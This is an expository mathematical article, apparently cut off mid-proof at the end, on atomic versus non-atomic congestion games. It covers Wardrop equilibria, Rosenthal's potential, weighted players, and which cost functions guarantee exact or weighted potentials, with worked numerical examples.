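# Atomic and non-atomic players in congestion games: how indivisible weight changes equilibrium analysis

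## The models: who the players are and how much load each one moves

A congestion game is a mathematical model of self-interested players who share a set of facilities, where the cost of using each facility depends on how heavily the players use it. The standard example is drivers choosing among roads. Other examples are firms sending data over shared links and owners of computing jobs choosing among machines. Transport engineers, economists and computer scientists use these games to work out what stable outcome selfish choices lead to, and how much worse it is than a planned allocation.

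One car among thousands has almost no effect on the traffic around it, so a model loses little accuracy by treating the traffic as a fluid. A haulier who must send a whole convoy down a single road changes the traffic on that road, and must account for this when choosing it. Much of the theory of congestion games depends on this difference in player size, and even more of it depends on whether the large players are all the same size.

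### Resources, loads and costs

Every model has a finite set of resources, such as road segments or machines. Each player chooses from a finite list of strategies, and each strategy is a set of resources used together, such as the road segments along a route. In a singleton game, every strategy consists of one resource. A player's weight is the load it adds to each resource it uses, and the load L_e on resource e is the total weight of the players who use e. A cost function c_e gives the cost per unit of weight on e at each load, so c_e(L_e) might be the number of minutes that every vehicle needs on a road when the load is L_e. The cost of a strategy is the sum of these amounts over its resources. A player's cost therefore depends on its own path and the amount of traffic along it, not on who the other travellers are (Roughgarden 2007, *Routing Games*).

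In traffic models the cost functions are normally continuous and never fall as load rises. Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, also allow costs that fall. This can happen when the users of a facility share a fixed charge in proportion to their use. Each user then pays less per unit of weight as the load grows, and so benefits when others join.

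A profile lists one strategy for each player. It is a pure equilibrium if no player can lower its cost by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Players may also choose at random, using a mixed strategy that assigns a probability to each available strategy. In a mixed equilibrium, each player uses a mixed strategy and none can lower its expected cost by deviating alone. Both are called Nash equilibria, after John Nash, who proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one mixed equilibrium. His theorem does not guarantee a pure one.

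### Wardrop's continuum

In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), Wardrop asked how traffic would divide among alternative routes after a road improvement. Engineers usually made a rather arbitrary assumption about speeds on the new roads, then assigned every vehicle to the quickest route. Wardrop objected that speed depends on flow, so the redistribution of traffic changes the speeds on which the prediction was based.

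In Wardrop's set-up a flow of Q vehicles per hour has a choice of D routes between the same two places. An amount q_i takes route i, and the q_i may be any non-negative numbers that add up to Q. The journey time on route i is

t_i = b_i / (1 − q_i/p_i),

where b_i is the time when the route carries none of this flow, and p_i is a constant that reflects the road's capacity: as q_i approaches p_i, the journey time grows without bound. Wardrop then proposed two criteria for choosing the q_i. Under the first, the journey times on all the routes in use are equal, and they are less than the times "which would be experienced by a single vehicle on any unused route". Under the second, the average journey time is as small as possible. Wardrop thought the first the likelier description of what drivers do, since traffic might settle into a state in which no driver gains by switching, and the second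 the more efficient arrangement. A division of the flow that meets the first criterion now bears the name Wardrop equilibrium.

A numerical example shows how the first criterion works. Suppose two routes have b_1 = 10 minutes and b_2 = 20 minutes, and p_1 and p_2 are both 100 vehicles per hour. If Q is 40, all the traffic takes the first route, which takes 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 minutes, still less than 20. If Q is 100, 66⅔ vehicles per hour take the first route and 33⅓ take the second, and both routes take 30 minutes. Fractional vehicles are allowed because the model treats flow as a fluid. More importantly, the model assumes that a driver's own car adds nothing to the load, so when Q is 40, a driver considering the empty second route expects it to take b_2, the time at zero flow.

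A non-atomic player is one member of a continuum whose own choice has no effect on any load. (The word comes from measure theory, where an atom is a lump of positive size that does not divide into smaller ones.) Wardrop did not write about games or players. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, find the same behavioural principle in earlier work by Kohl and by Knight. They credit Beckmann and coauthors with formalising it mathematically, and Charnes and Cooper with first noticing that it is related to Nash's concept. The modern form allows several populations, each with its own total load and list of strategies. In equilibrium, each population puts load only on the strategies that have the lowest cost for it at the prevailing loads.

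### Rosenthal's finite game

Robert Rosenthal's *The network equilibrium problem in integers* (1973) models n individuals who each select one path through a network, where the cost on each arc depends on how many individuals use it. Rosenthal describes the players as "discrete decision makers each controlling an indivisible unit of flow", and offers the game as an alternative to the usual continuous-flow model. Rosenthal's model is atomic, meaning that each player's choice changes the loads, and unsplittable, meaning that each player must place its whole weight on one strategy. A game of this kind, with finitely many players of the same weight, is called a unit-weight game. The common weight can be set to 1 because one can always rewrite the cost functions in terms of the number of users.

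Writers often place Wardrop's and Rosenthal's models under the single heading of congestion games. For example, Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria, the Price of Anarchy and the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, present Wardrop's model as a weighted network congestion game in which weight can be split into arbitrary pieces. The grouping is defensible, since the resources and cost functions are the same. Roughgarden builds both kinds of game from a network, a list of origins and destinations with an amount of traffic for each, and a cost function for each edge. The games differ only in what the traffic amounts represent. In the non-atomic game, an amount of traffic stands for a large population of independent travellers, while in the atomic game it belongs to a single player who must send all of it down one path.

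Rosenthal gave two reasons for not simply solving the continuous model and rounding the answer. One is that the continuous solution can be hard to interpret. Suppose a single traveller must choose between two arcs, either of which would take one unit of time. The continuous solution sends half a traveller along each arc, and both halves arrive in less than one unit of time, but an actual traveller has to take one arc and spend the full unit.

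The second reason is that the continuous model's loads can be badly wrong. Suppose six travellers start at the same node and each has a different destination. Each can take a direct road that nobody else uses, with a cost of 40 times the square of its flow, or an indirect route over a shared road, with a cost of 7 plus its flow. In the continuous solution, half of each traveller's flow goes each way, because both options then cost 10 (40 × ¼ on the direct road and 7 + 3 on the shared road). But a whole traveller on a direct road faces a cost of 40, while the shared road costs only 13 even with all six on it. In the only equilibrium of the finite game, everyone therefore takes the shared road, and its load is 6 instead of the 3 in the continuous model. The discrepancy comes mostly from the direct roads, where one traveller is all of the traffic rather than a modest part of it, as on the shared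 road.

So having a finite number of players matters even when they all have equal weight. Rosenthal showed that every unit-weight game still has a pure equilibrium, using what later authors call a potential function.

### Players of unequal weight

A weighted game keeps Rosenthal's finite set of players and his rule that each must choose one strategy, but lets player i have any positive weight w_i, so a lorry can add more to congestion than a motorcycle. Gairing and colleagues trace this extension to Igal Milchtaich. A second line of work began with Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, who studied players of different weights choosing among parallel links, each with a delay proportional to its load. *Selfish unsplittable flows*, by Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis, extended that model to weighted congestion games more generally. Rosenthal's existence theorem does not extend to weighted games,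 which may have no pure equilibrium even with two players. The theory of finite games therefore differs from that of the continuum when weights are both unequal and indivisible. If large players can instead divide their weight among several strategies, as a carrier with many lorries can, the game is an atomic splittable one.

The three main models differ in the comparison a player makes before moving. The conditions below are for a player on resource e who is considering resource f.

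| Model | Players | The player stays on e if |
|---|---|---|
| Wardrop's continuum | a continuum, each with no effect on any load | c_e(L_e) ≤ c_f(L_f) |
| Unit-weight game | finitely many, each of weight 1 | c_e(L_e) ≤ c_f(L_f + 1) |
| Weighted game | finitely many, player i of weight w_i | c_e(L_e) ≤ c_f(L_f + w_i) |

The left-hand sides have the same form because L_e already includes the weight of the player using e. On the right, an atomic player adds its own weight to the load on the resource it would switch to. For strategies with several resources, each side is a sum over those resources. Resources in both the old and the new strategy keep their loads, and the player adds its weight only to the resources that are new to it.

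In the continuum, if both e and f carry load, the inequality must hold in both directions, so the two costs are equal. With atomic players, the cost of e may exceed that of f in equilibrium, provided that any player moving from e to f would raise the cost of f to at least the current cost of e. The difference that equilibrium allows depends on the weight of the player who would move, so in a weighted game one player may gain by leaving a resource while another player on the same resource would not.

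Take two resources, each with a cost equal to its load, and two players of weight 3 and weight 1. If they choose different resources, the loads are (3, 1). The heavy player's cost per unit of weight is 3 and would rise to 1 + 3 = 4 if it moved. The light player's cost is 1 and would rise to 3 + 1 = 4. Neither gains by moving, so this is a pure equilibrium, although one resource costs three times as much as the other. For a continuum of players with the same total load of 4, (3, 1) is not an equilibrium, since any infinitesimal player on the first resource could cut its cost from 3 to almost exactly 1 by moving. The equilibrium is (2, 2), where everyone's cost is 2. Four players of weight 1 also end up at (2, 2), because from (3, 1) a player on the crowded resource could cut its cost from 3 to 2 by moving. In this example, the loads stay unequal with two players because the heavy player must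 put all three units of its weight on the same resource.

The same two players also have a mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses a resource by tossing a fair coin. Loads are now random, and *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) states the equilibrium condition in terms of the load a player would meet on a resource if it went there, which is its own weight plus the random weight of the others. The heavy player's expected cost per unit is 3 + ½ = 3.5 on either resource, and the light player's is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so neither can gain by changing its probabilities. The expected load on each resource is 2, as in the continuum, but both players have a higher expected cost per unit than the 2 that a member of the continuum faces. The actual loads are (4, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) or (0, 4), each with probability one quarter, and never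 (2, 2). Rosenthal warned that randomised strategies do not correspond to fractional solutions of the continuous model, as this example shows.

### Cost per unit and total cost

The comparisons so far use cost per unit of weight. The theory of weighted games more commonly uses a player's total cost, which is its weight times the unit cost of its strategy. If a road takes 3 minutes per vehicle, a convoy of three vehicles has a total cost of 9 vehicle-minutes. *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2011) defines the game this way and calls games without the weight factor "normalized". Gairing and colleagues use normalized games.

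Both conventions give the same pure and mixed equilibria, because multiplying all of one player's costs by the same positive number does not change which of two strategies has the lower cost for that player. The improving moves are also the same under both.

A congestion game whose players have different weights may have no exact potential. An exact potential is a function of the whole profile that changes, whenever a single player moves, by exactly the change in that player's cost. A weighted potential changes by the mover's cost change times a positive constant specific to that player. In the earlier example, suppose the players of weight 3 and 1 both start on the first resource. The heavy player moves to the second resource, then the light one does, then the heavy one moves back, and then the light one moves back. In unit costs, the changes for the mover are −1, +3, −1 and +3, which add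 up to 4. Both players are back where they started, so any function of the profile must have returned to its initial value. No exact potential therefore exists for these costs.

In total costs, the heavy player's changes are three times as large, so the sequence becomes −3, +3, −3, +3, which sums to zero. The game now has an exact potential, which equals 3 when the players share a resource and 0 when they do not. With unit costs, the same function is a weighted potential whose constants are the players' weights, 3 and 1. Whether a weighted game has an exact potential can therefore depend on the cost convention, even with the same players and roads.

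## How a potential function proves that equilibrium exists

An equilibrium must satisfy every player's condition at once, and the definition does not guarantee that any profile does. A potential function replaces these conditions with a single minimisation problem, and it is often easy to show that a minimum exists. Both the continuum game and the unit-weight game have such a function, and the formulas are almost identical, except that the first uses an integral and the second a sum. However, the continuum game's function is usually minimised by a single set of loads, while a unit-weight game may have several quite different equilibria.

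### The integral for a continuum

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, turned Wardrop's first criterion into an optimisation problem. They had in mind ordinary motorists, who treat traffic conditions as unaffected by their own choices. Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, set aside large trucking firms and the armed forces as exceptions that would need an altered model.

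Suppose the traffic puts load L_e on each resource e. The function to minimise is

Φ(L) = Σ_e ∫₀^{L_e} c_e(t) dt,

the sum over resources of the area under the cost curve from zero to the current load. One can picture traffic entering an empty road a little at a time, with each small amount paying the cost that it finds on arrival. The integral adds up those payments. It differs from the total time that drivers spend on the road, L_e c_e(L_e), because on a congested road the early arrivals also suffer delays caused by those who come later.

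Any division of the traffic that minimises Φ is a Wardrop equilibrium. To prove this, suppose that strategy P carries some load although another strategy Q, open to the same population, costs less. Moving a small amount of traffic ε from P to Q increases the integral by about ε c_e(L_e) on each resource e that belongs only to Q, and decreases it by about ε c_e(L_e) on each resource e that belongs only to P. Resources in both strategies keep their loads. Φ therefore decreases by about ε times the difference between the two strategies' costs, so the original division did not minimise Φ. If the cost functions are continuous, Φ is also continuous, and it has a minimum because the possible divisions of the traffic form a closed and bounded set.

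Without the assumption of continuity, a Wardrop equilibrium may not exist, as Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, where cost functions can jump. For example, suppose one unit of traffic chooses between a road that costs 1 at any load and a second road that costs 0 up to a load of ½ and 2 beyond it. If the second road carries ½ or less, drivers on the first road would rather be on the second. If it carries more, its drivers would rather be on the first. Φ still has a minimum, at the even split. The paper therefore uses a weaker condition, in which drivers compare their current cost with the cost just after a tiny amount of traffic has made the same switch. The even split meets this condition, since any addition to the second road would raise its cost to 2.

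If costs never fall as load rises, every equilibrium also minimises Φ. In that case Φ is convex, which means that its graph never dips below a tangent. Take an equilibrium with loads L and any other possible division with loads L′. Convexity gives

Φ(L′) ≥ Φ(L) + Σ_e c_e(L_e)(L′_e − L_e).

The sum on the right is the total cost of L′ minus the total cost of L, with every resource held at its equilibrium cost. At those fixed costs, all the traffic in L uses the cheapest strategies open to it, so no other division can cost less. The sum is therefore at least zero, so Φ(L′) is at least Φ(L).

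With strictly increasing costs, Φ is strictly convex in the loads, so only one set of loads can minimise it. Different route choices can still produce those loads. Suppose drivers choose between roads A and B and then between roads C and D, and each road carries half the traffic. Half the drivers might take A then C and the rest B then D, or half might take A then D and the rest B then C. If costs are merely nondecreasing, the loads can also vary, since two roads that both cost 5 at any load can share the traffic in any proportion. Even then, each resource has the same cost in every equilibrium.

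Uniqueness can fail when costs fall with load. Take two facilities that each cost 3 minus their load, with a total load of 2. The even split, where both facilities cost 2, is an equilibrium, but it maximises Φ. Φ is smallest when everyone uses the same facility at a cost of 1, and both of these outcomes are also equilibria. Uniqueness also depends on all users having the same cost functions. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, observes that a network with many users may have several equilibrium flows if congestion affects some users more than others.

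In *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, Boyce (2013) traces the minimisation problem to work in 1952–54 and to the conditions for constrained optimisation that Kuhn and Tucker had recently derived. The constraints here are that no strategy can carry a negative load and that each population's loads must add up to its total. The Kuhn–Tucker conditions then require every strategy in use to have the same cost, and every unused strategy to cost at least as much. Beckmann and his coauthors also let the amount of travel respond to its cost. According to Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, they discussed the simpler case of a fixed amount of traffic but did not formulate it mathematically. They also noted the resemblance to mechanics, where equilibria also solve minimisation problems.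 Drivers' choices minimise Φ without any driver intending it, much as a hanging chain settles into the shape that minimises its energy.

### The sum for equal atomic players

In a unit-weight game, let n_e be the number of players who use resource e in profile s. Rosenthal's potential is

Φ(s) = Σ_e [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(n_e)].

Suppose one player switches from strategy S to strategy T while everyone else stays put. Resources that belong to both strategies, or to neither, keep the same number of users, so their part of Φ stays the same. Each resource that the player leaves goes from n_e users to n_e − 1, and its sum loses the last term, c_e(n_e), which is exactly what the player was paying there. Each resource that the player joins goes from n_e users to n_e + 1, and its sum gains the term c_e(n_e + 1), which is exactly what the player now pays there. The change in Φ is therefore

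Σ_{e in T only} c_e(n_e + 1) − Σ_{e in S only} c_e(n_e),

and this is also the change in the player's own cost. Φ is an exact potential.

The game has finitely many profiles, so at least one of them minimizes Φ. Any such profile is a pure equilibrium, because if a player could reduce its own cost by moving, the move would also lower Φ, which is impossible. Rosenthal points out that the proof does not assume that costs are nonnegative or nondecreasing, so it also covers facilities whose users share a fixed charge.

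The proof depends on the players having equal weights. As with the integral, one can picture the users of a resource joining one at a time, the first paying c_e(1), the second c_e(2) and so on. Only the last to join pays the current cost of the resource, c_e(n_e). Equal players could have joined in any order without changing the sum of these costs, so whichever user is about to leave can be counted as the last. With unequal weights, the sum would generally depend on the order. In *Restoring Pure Equilibria to Weighted Congestion Games*, Kollias and Roughgarden build a potential in the same way for a different method of charging weighted players, and most of their proof is spent showing that the order does not matter.

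Rosenthal's example of six travellers, from the previous section, shows how much the integral and the sum can differ. The cost of a direct road is 40 times the square of its flow, and the cost of the shared road is 7 plus its flow. When everyone takes the direct roads, Rosenthal's sum is 6 × 40 = 240. The first traveller to switch to the shared road lowers their cost from 40 to 8, so the potential falls by 32, to 208. The other five switches lower it by 31, 30, 29, 28 and 27, to its minimum of 63, with all six travellers on the shared road.

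In the continuous model, a direct road with a full unit of flow contributes only 40/3, or about 13.3, because the integral includes the low costs at flows between 0 and 1. Φ is 80 when all the traffic uses the direct roads, 35.5 when half of it uses the shared road, and 60 when all of it does. Rosenthal notes that the integral and the sum would agree if the continuous model's cost functions were suitable step functions. The cost would have to equal c_e(1) at every flow up to 1, c_e(2) at every flow above 1 and up to 2, and so on.

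### Why the finite game can have several equilibria

A smaller example of Rosenthal's has two equilibria. Two travellers leave the same town for different destinations, and each can start on either the north road or the south road. The cost of using either road is the square of the number of travellers on it. The onward roads add no cost, except that traveller 2 incurs an extra cost of 1 after taking the south road.

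| Traveller 1 | Traveller 2 | Cost to traveller 1 | Cost to traveller 2 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | north | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| north | south | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| south | north | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| south | south | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The travellers are in equilibrium whenever they take different roads. If traveller 1 is on the north road and traveller 2 on the south, the potential is 3. Swapping roads would lower it to 2 and save traveller 2 the extra charge. But whoever moved first would join the other, face a cost of 4, and raise the potential to 5 or 6. The potential is therefore at a local minimum, though not its lowest value, because no single player's move can reduce it.

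Suppose each traveller is replaced by a continuum of drivers whose total load is 1. With the first population on the north road and the second on the south, the second population has a cost of 2, while the north road's cost is only 1. Any one of the second population's drivers could move to the north road without raising its cost, so this is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium has the first population on the south road and the second on the north. In general, if the continuum's potential is convex and the current division does not minimise it, shifting a little traffic towards a minimising division always lowers the potential. Atomic players cannot make such small shifts, and they move one at a time. Christodoulou and colleagues describe the pure equilibria of the atomic game as local optima of its potential and the equilibria of the non-atomic game as global minimisers.

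Rosenthal's potential also shows that players can find an equilibrium without coordination. Every improving move lowers Φ, so a sequence of such moves never returns to an earlier profile. There are finitely many profiles, so the sequence must end, and it can end only at a pure equilibrium. This is the finite improvement property. It does not guarantee that players reach equilibrium quickly, and it applies only when they move one at a time. If both travellers start on the north road and switch to the south road at the same moment, both then have a reason to switch back.

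A game can have the finite improvement property without having an exact potential. It is enough to have a generalised ordinal potential, which is a function that falls by any amount with every improving move. An ordinal potential must also fall only when the mover's cost falls. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) shows how to construct a generalised ordinal potential for any finite game without improvement cycles. The construction counts, for each profile, the other profiles from which some sequence of improving moves leads to it. An improving move from s to s′ raises this count, because every profile that leads to s also leads to s′, and s itself is now counted too. The negative of the count therefore falls with every improving move.

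A game with no potential of either kind may still have a pure equilibrium. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two players choose among three facilities and value them differently. Six improving moves bring them back to their starting choices, so no function can fall with every move, yet the game has two pure equilibria.

### Which games have an exact potential

In *Potential Games* (1996), Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley used Rosenthal's device to define a class of games. An exact potential game is any game that has an exact potential, whether or not it involves roads or congestion. They also defined broader classes using weighted and ordinal potentials. An exact potential is a weighted potential whose constants all equal 1, and every weighted potential is also an ordinal one.

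They also gave a way to test whether an exact potential exists without guessing the function. The test uses cycles in which two players, i and j, change strategies while all the others keep theirs fixed. Player i switches to another strategy, j does the same, i switches back, and then j switches back. A finite game has an exact potential if and only if, for every such cycle, the changes in cost to the player who moves at each step sum to zero.

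If a potential exists, the sum must be zero because the potential returns to its starting value. For the converse, we can set Φ to zero at any one profile and find its value at another by following a sequence of single-player moves there and adding up the movers' cost changes. This works only if every sequence between the same two profiles gives the same total, which is equivalent to the changes around every closed sequence summing to zero. Four-step cycles suffice because we can break any longer closed sequence into four-step cycles and closed sequences in which only one player moves, where the changes automatically sum to zero.

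The two-traveller game passes the test. Suppose both travellers start on the north road. Traveller 2 moves south and saves 2, traveller 1 moves south and loses 3, traveller 2 returns north and saves 4, and traveller 1 returns north and loses 3. The savings and the losses each total 6, so the changes sum to zero.

The test requires a symmetry in which j's switch alters the cost change that i would face by exactly as much as i's switch alters the cost change that j would face. Moving from north to south lowers traveller 1's cost by 3 if traveller 2 is on the north road and raises it by 3 if traveller 2 is on the south road, a difference of 6. The same move lowers traveller 2's cost by 2 if traveller 1 is on the north road and raises it by 4 if traveller 1 is on the south road, also a difference of 6. Unit-weight games always have this symmetry, because two players who share a resource change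 each other's cost there by the same amount. The players of weight 3 and 1 in the previous section lack it when costs are per unit of weight, because on a shared resource the heavy player adds 3 to the light player's cost and the light player adds only 1 to the heavy player's.

A similar condition arises in the continuum if traffic on one road affects travel time on another. As Boyce and colleagues recount, Stella Dafermos showed in the early 1970s that drivers' equilibrium still solves a convex minimisation problem if these effects are symmetric, meaning that an extra car on either road slows the other road by the same amount. The condition would fail at a junction where traffic on the main road delays the side road but not the reverse. In such cases, researchers describe the equilibrium by a variational inequality, a system of conditions that need not come from minimising any function.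 In *Large Population Potential Games*, Sandholm (2009) draws on Beckmann's work and Monderer and Shapley's to define potential games for large populations in general.

Monderer and Shapley's equivalence theorem states that every finite game with an exact potential is a unit-weight congestion game in another form. To see why, let C_i be player i's cost. When i moves, C_i and Φ change by the same amount, so the difference between them can depend only on the other players' strategies. Writing s_−i for the list of those strategies,

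C_i(s) = Φ(s) + D_i(s_−i).

A separate set of resources reproduces each term. For the first term, there is one resource for every profile s, and each player uses it only when playing the strategy that s assigns to that player. All n players therefore use the resource only if the actual profile is s. Its cost is Φ(s) when it has n users and 0 when it has fewer.

For the second term, we create a resource for every player i and every possible list s_−i. Player i always uses it, and every other player uses it only when they depart from the list. Player i is therefore alone on the resource exactly when the others follow the list. The resource costs D_i(s_−i) when it has one user and 0 when it has more. Each player's total cost is now the same as in the original game.

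The resulting game may not resemble traffic, since it needs at least one resource for every profile and its costs can be negative or fall as load rises. Rosenthal's proof allows such costs. Some weighted games also have a unit-weight equivalent. The game between the players of weight 3 and weight 1 does when their costs are total costs, because it then has an exact potential.

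## Why unequal indivisible weights break the exact potential

When players have unequal weights, the sum in Rosenthal's potential usually depends on the order in which they join a resource. For most cost functions, this rules out every exact potential, not only Rosenthal's.

### Two players on one road

Suppose a light player of weight 1 and a heavy player of weight 2 can each use a shared road, whose cost per unit of weight is x² at load x, or a private road with zero cost. A player's total cost is its weight times the cost per unit. If the light player joins the shared road first, its cost is 1 × 1² = 1. The heavy player then raises the load to 3 and incurs a cost of 2 × 3² = 18, for a sum of 19. If the heavy player joins first, its cost is 2 × 2² = 8 and the light player's is then 1 × 3² = 9, for a sum of 17.

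Let Φ be zero when both players are on their private roads. When a player joins the shared road, an exact potential must rise by the same amount as that player's cost. With both players on the shared road, Φ would have to equal 1 + 18 = 19 if the light player joined first and 8 + 9 = 17 if the heavy player did. Φ can have only one value at each profile, so this game has no exact potential. The cycle test from the previous section gives the same result. If the light player joins, the heavy player joins, the light player leaves and the heavy player leaves, the cost changes sum to 1 + 18 − 9 − 8 = 2 instead of 0.

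With the cost function x, the conflict disappears because the players' costs sum to 7 in either order. If the light player joins first, its cost is 1 and the heavy player's is 2 × 3 = 6. If the heavy player joins first, its cost is 2 × 2 = 4 and the light player's is 3.

A graph of cost per unit against load shows why a straight line behaves differently. Each arriving player adds a rectangle whose width is the player's weight and whose height is the cost per unit after the player has joined. If costs rise with load, the rectangles form a staircase that sticks out above the cost curve. On a straight line of slope a, the part of a player's rectangle above the line is a triangle of width w and height aw, so its area is aw²/2 wherever the player comes in the order. On a curve that grows steeper, a wide rectangle sticks out more if it is further to the right. With cost x² and players of weight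 1 and 2, the area under the curve from 0 to 3 is 9, and the total area of the rectangles above the curve is 10 when the heavy player joins last and 8 when it joins first.

### The size of the discrepancy

The same comparison works for any cost function c and any load L that other players have already put on the resource. Players of weight w₁ and w₂ join in one order or the other. The two sums are

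w₁c(L + w₁) + w₂c(L + w₁ + w₂) and w₂c(L + w₂) + w₁c(L + w₁ + w₂),

and they are equal exactly when

w₁[c(L + w₁ + w₂) − c(L + w₁)] = w₂[c(L + w₁ + w₂) − c(L + w₂)].

The left side is how much player 2's arrival adds to player 1's total cost, and the right side is how much player 1's arrival adds to player 2's. In the example with x², the heavy player adds 9 − 1 = 8 to the light player's cost, while the light player adds 2 × (9 − 4) = 10 to the heavy player's.

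If c is smooth, we can expand both sides around L. Up to terms in the second derivative,

c(L + w₁ + w₂) − c(L + w₁) ≈ c′w₂ + (c″/2)(w₂² + 2w₁w₂),

c(L + w₁ + w₂) − c(L + w₂) ≈ c′w₁ + (c″/2)(w₁² + 2w₁w₂).

Multiplying the first line by w₁ and the second by w₂ gives the term c′w₁w₂ in both, so the slope of the cost function cancels. What remains of the left side minus the right side is

(c″/2) w₁w₂(w₁ − w₂).

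The second derivative of x² is 2 and all higher derivatives are zero, so the formula is exact. It gives 1 × 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, which is 8 − 10.

The discrepancy therefore arises only when the weights are unequal and the cost curve is nonlinear. It also shrinks as players become smaller. If every weight falls by a factor of ten, the discrepancy for each pair of players falls by a factor of about a thousand. Keeping the total load the same then requires ten times as many players, and so about a hundred times as many pairs. As a result, the total discrepancy falls by a factor of about ten.

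The table shows what happens when equal numbers of light and heavy players share the road with cost x² and the total load stays at 3.

| Players of each kind | Weights | Sum, light players first | Sum, heavy players first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 19 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 9.865 | 9.665 |
| 100 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 9.085 | 9.065 |

As the steps of the staircase narrow, their order matters less and both sums approach 9, the area under the curve. This area is the continuum's potential for this road.

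### Affine costs

An affine cost function has the form c_e(x) = a_e x + b_e, and its graph is a straight line. As Harks and colleagues recount, Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis proved that every weighted game with affine costs has an exact potential. Adding the triangles to the area under each line gives

Φ(s) = Σ_e [(a_e/2)(L_e² + Σ_{i on e} w_i²) + b_e L_e],

where the inner sum runs over the players who use resource e. When player i joins a resource with load L, the term L² rises by 2Lw_i + w_i² and the inner sum rises by w_i². The resource's part of Φ therefore rises by

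(a_e/2)(2Lw_i + 2w_i²) + b_e w_i = w_i[a_e(L + w_i) + b_e],

which is the player's total cost there. Leaving a resource reverses the change, so for any switch between strategies, Φ changes by exactly the change in the mover's cost.

For the earlier game between players of weight 3 and 1, this formula gives 13 if they share a resource and 10 if they do not. These values equal the potential already found for that game plus a constant of 10.

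*Congestion Games with Variable Demands* (2010) writes the affine potential as Rosenthal's sum, with the players joining in a fixed numerical order. In that model, each player also chooses how much weight to send and gains a benefit from sending it. The game still has an exact potential because the sum does not depend on the order, whatever the weights are. We can therefore put a player who changes its weight last in the order, as we do with a player who changes its route.

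### Weighted potentials and exponential costs

A game without an exact potential may still have a weighted one. In the game with x², if the light player's costs are multiplied by 5 and the heavy player's by 4, the sum is 77 in either order. It is 5 × 1 + 4 × 18 if the light player joins first and 4 × 8 + 5 × 9 if the heavy player does. The factors 5 and 4 work because they equalise the players' effects on each other, which were 8 and 10.

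The game has no weighted potential either if we add a third player, of weight 1, who can also use the shared road or avoid it. While this player is on the road, the light player's cost is 4 without the heavy player and 16 with it, a difference of 12. The heavy player's cost is 18 without the light player and 32 with it, a difference of 14. The factors must now be in the ratio 7 to 6, but a weighted potential requires each player's factor to stay the same whatever the others do.

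Every game therefore has a weighted potential only if the ratio between these two effects does not depend on the background load. Harks and colleagues found the cost functions that meet this condition by studying loads that rise in small equal steps. Let the step be 1, the weights 1 and 2, and the background load m. The heavy player adds c(m + 3) − c(m + 1) to the light player's cost, which is the sum of the last two increases in the cost function. The light player adds 2[c(m + 3) − c(m + 2)] to the heavy player's cost, which is twice the last increase. The ratio between them is the same at every m only if each increase is a fixed multiple of the one before. The cost function is then affine if the multiple is 1 and exponential if it is any other positive number.

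For the simplest exponential, c_e(x) = exp(φx) with φ > 0, the weighted potential is

P(s) = Σ_e exp(φL_e).

It is easiest to check this with costs per unit of weight. When player i joins a resource with load L, P rises by

exp(φ(L + w_i)) − exp(φL) = [1 − exp(−φw_i)] × exp(φ(L + w_i)).

The last factor is the unit cost the player now faces. The bracketed factor is positive and depends only on the player's own weight, so it is that player's constant. For total costs instead of unit costs, the constant becomes [1 − exp(−φw_i)]/w_i.

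With the cost function 2^x and weights 1 and 2 again, the constants are 1 − ½ = ½ for the light player and 1 − ¼ = ¾ for the heavy one. P is 1 when the road is empty, 2 with the light player alone, 4 with the heavy player alone and 8 with both. When the heavy player joins the light one, for example, the unit cost is 8 and P rises by 6, which is ¾ of 8. The game still has no exact potential, because Rosenthal's sum in total costs depends on the order in which the players join. It is 2 + 16 = 18 if the light player joins first and 8 + 8 = 16 if the heavy player does.

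Resources may also have different scales and fixed charges. If the unit cost is a_e exp(φx) + b_e, the potential becomes

P(s) = Σ_e [a_e exp(φL_e) + b_e Σ_{i on e} (1 − exp(−φw_i))].

When the player joins, the extra term rises by b_e times the player's constant. If φ is negative, the constants are negative, and changing the sign of P makes them positive. Panagopoulou and Spirakis found a weighted potential for the plain exponential function, and Harks and colleagues extended the result to these more general costs.

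All resources must have the same exponent φ, because each player's constant depends on it. Suppose the light player has weight 1, the heavy player has weight 2, and costs are per unit. Their constants must then be in the ratio 2 to 3 for a road with cost 2^x, 4 to 5 for a road with cost 4^x, and 1 to 2 for a road whose cost equals its load. If both players can move between private roads and any two of these shared roads, no single pair of constants satisfies both ratios.

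### Which cost functions guarantee a potential

Harks and colleagues proved that these are the only cost functions that guarantee a potential. Let C be a set of cost functions, and consider all weighted games whose resource costs come from C, with any players, weights and strategies.

| Every such game has | if and only if C contains |
|---|---|
| an exact potential | only affine functions |
| a weighted potential | only affine functions, or only functions of the form a exp(φx) + b with the same φ |

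The result for exact potentials assumes only that the functions are locally bounded, which excludes functions that go to infinity at a finite positive load. The result for weighted potentials assumes that the functions are continuous. The coefficients a and b may differ between resources and may be negative.

The proof for exact potentials treats one of the two players as very small. Dividing the order condition by w₁w₂ gives

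[c(L + w₁ + w₂) − c(L + w₁)]/w₂ = [c(L + w₁ + w₂) − c(L + w₂)]/w₁.

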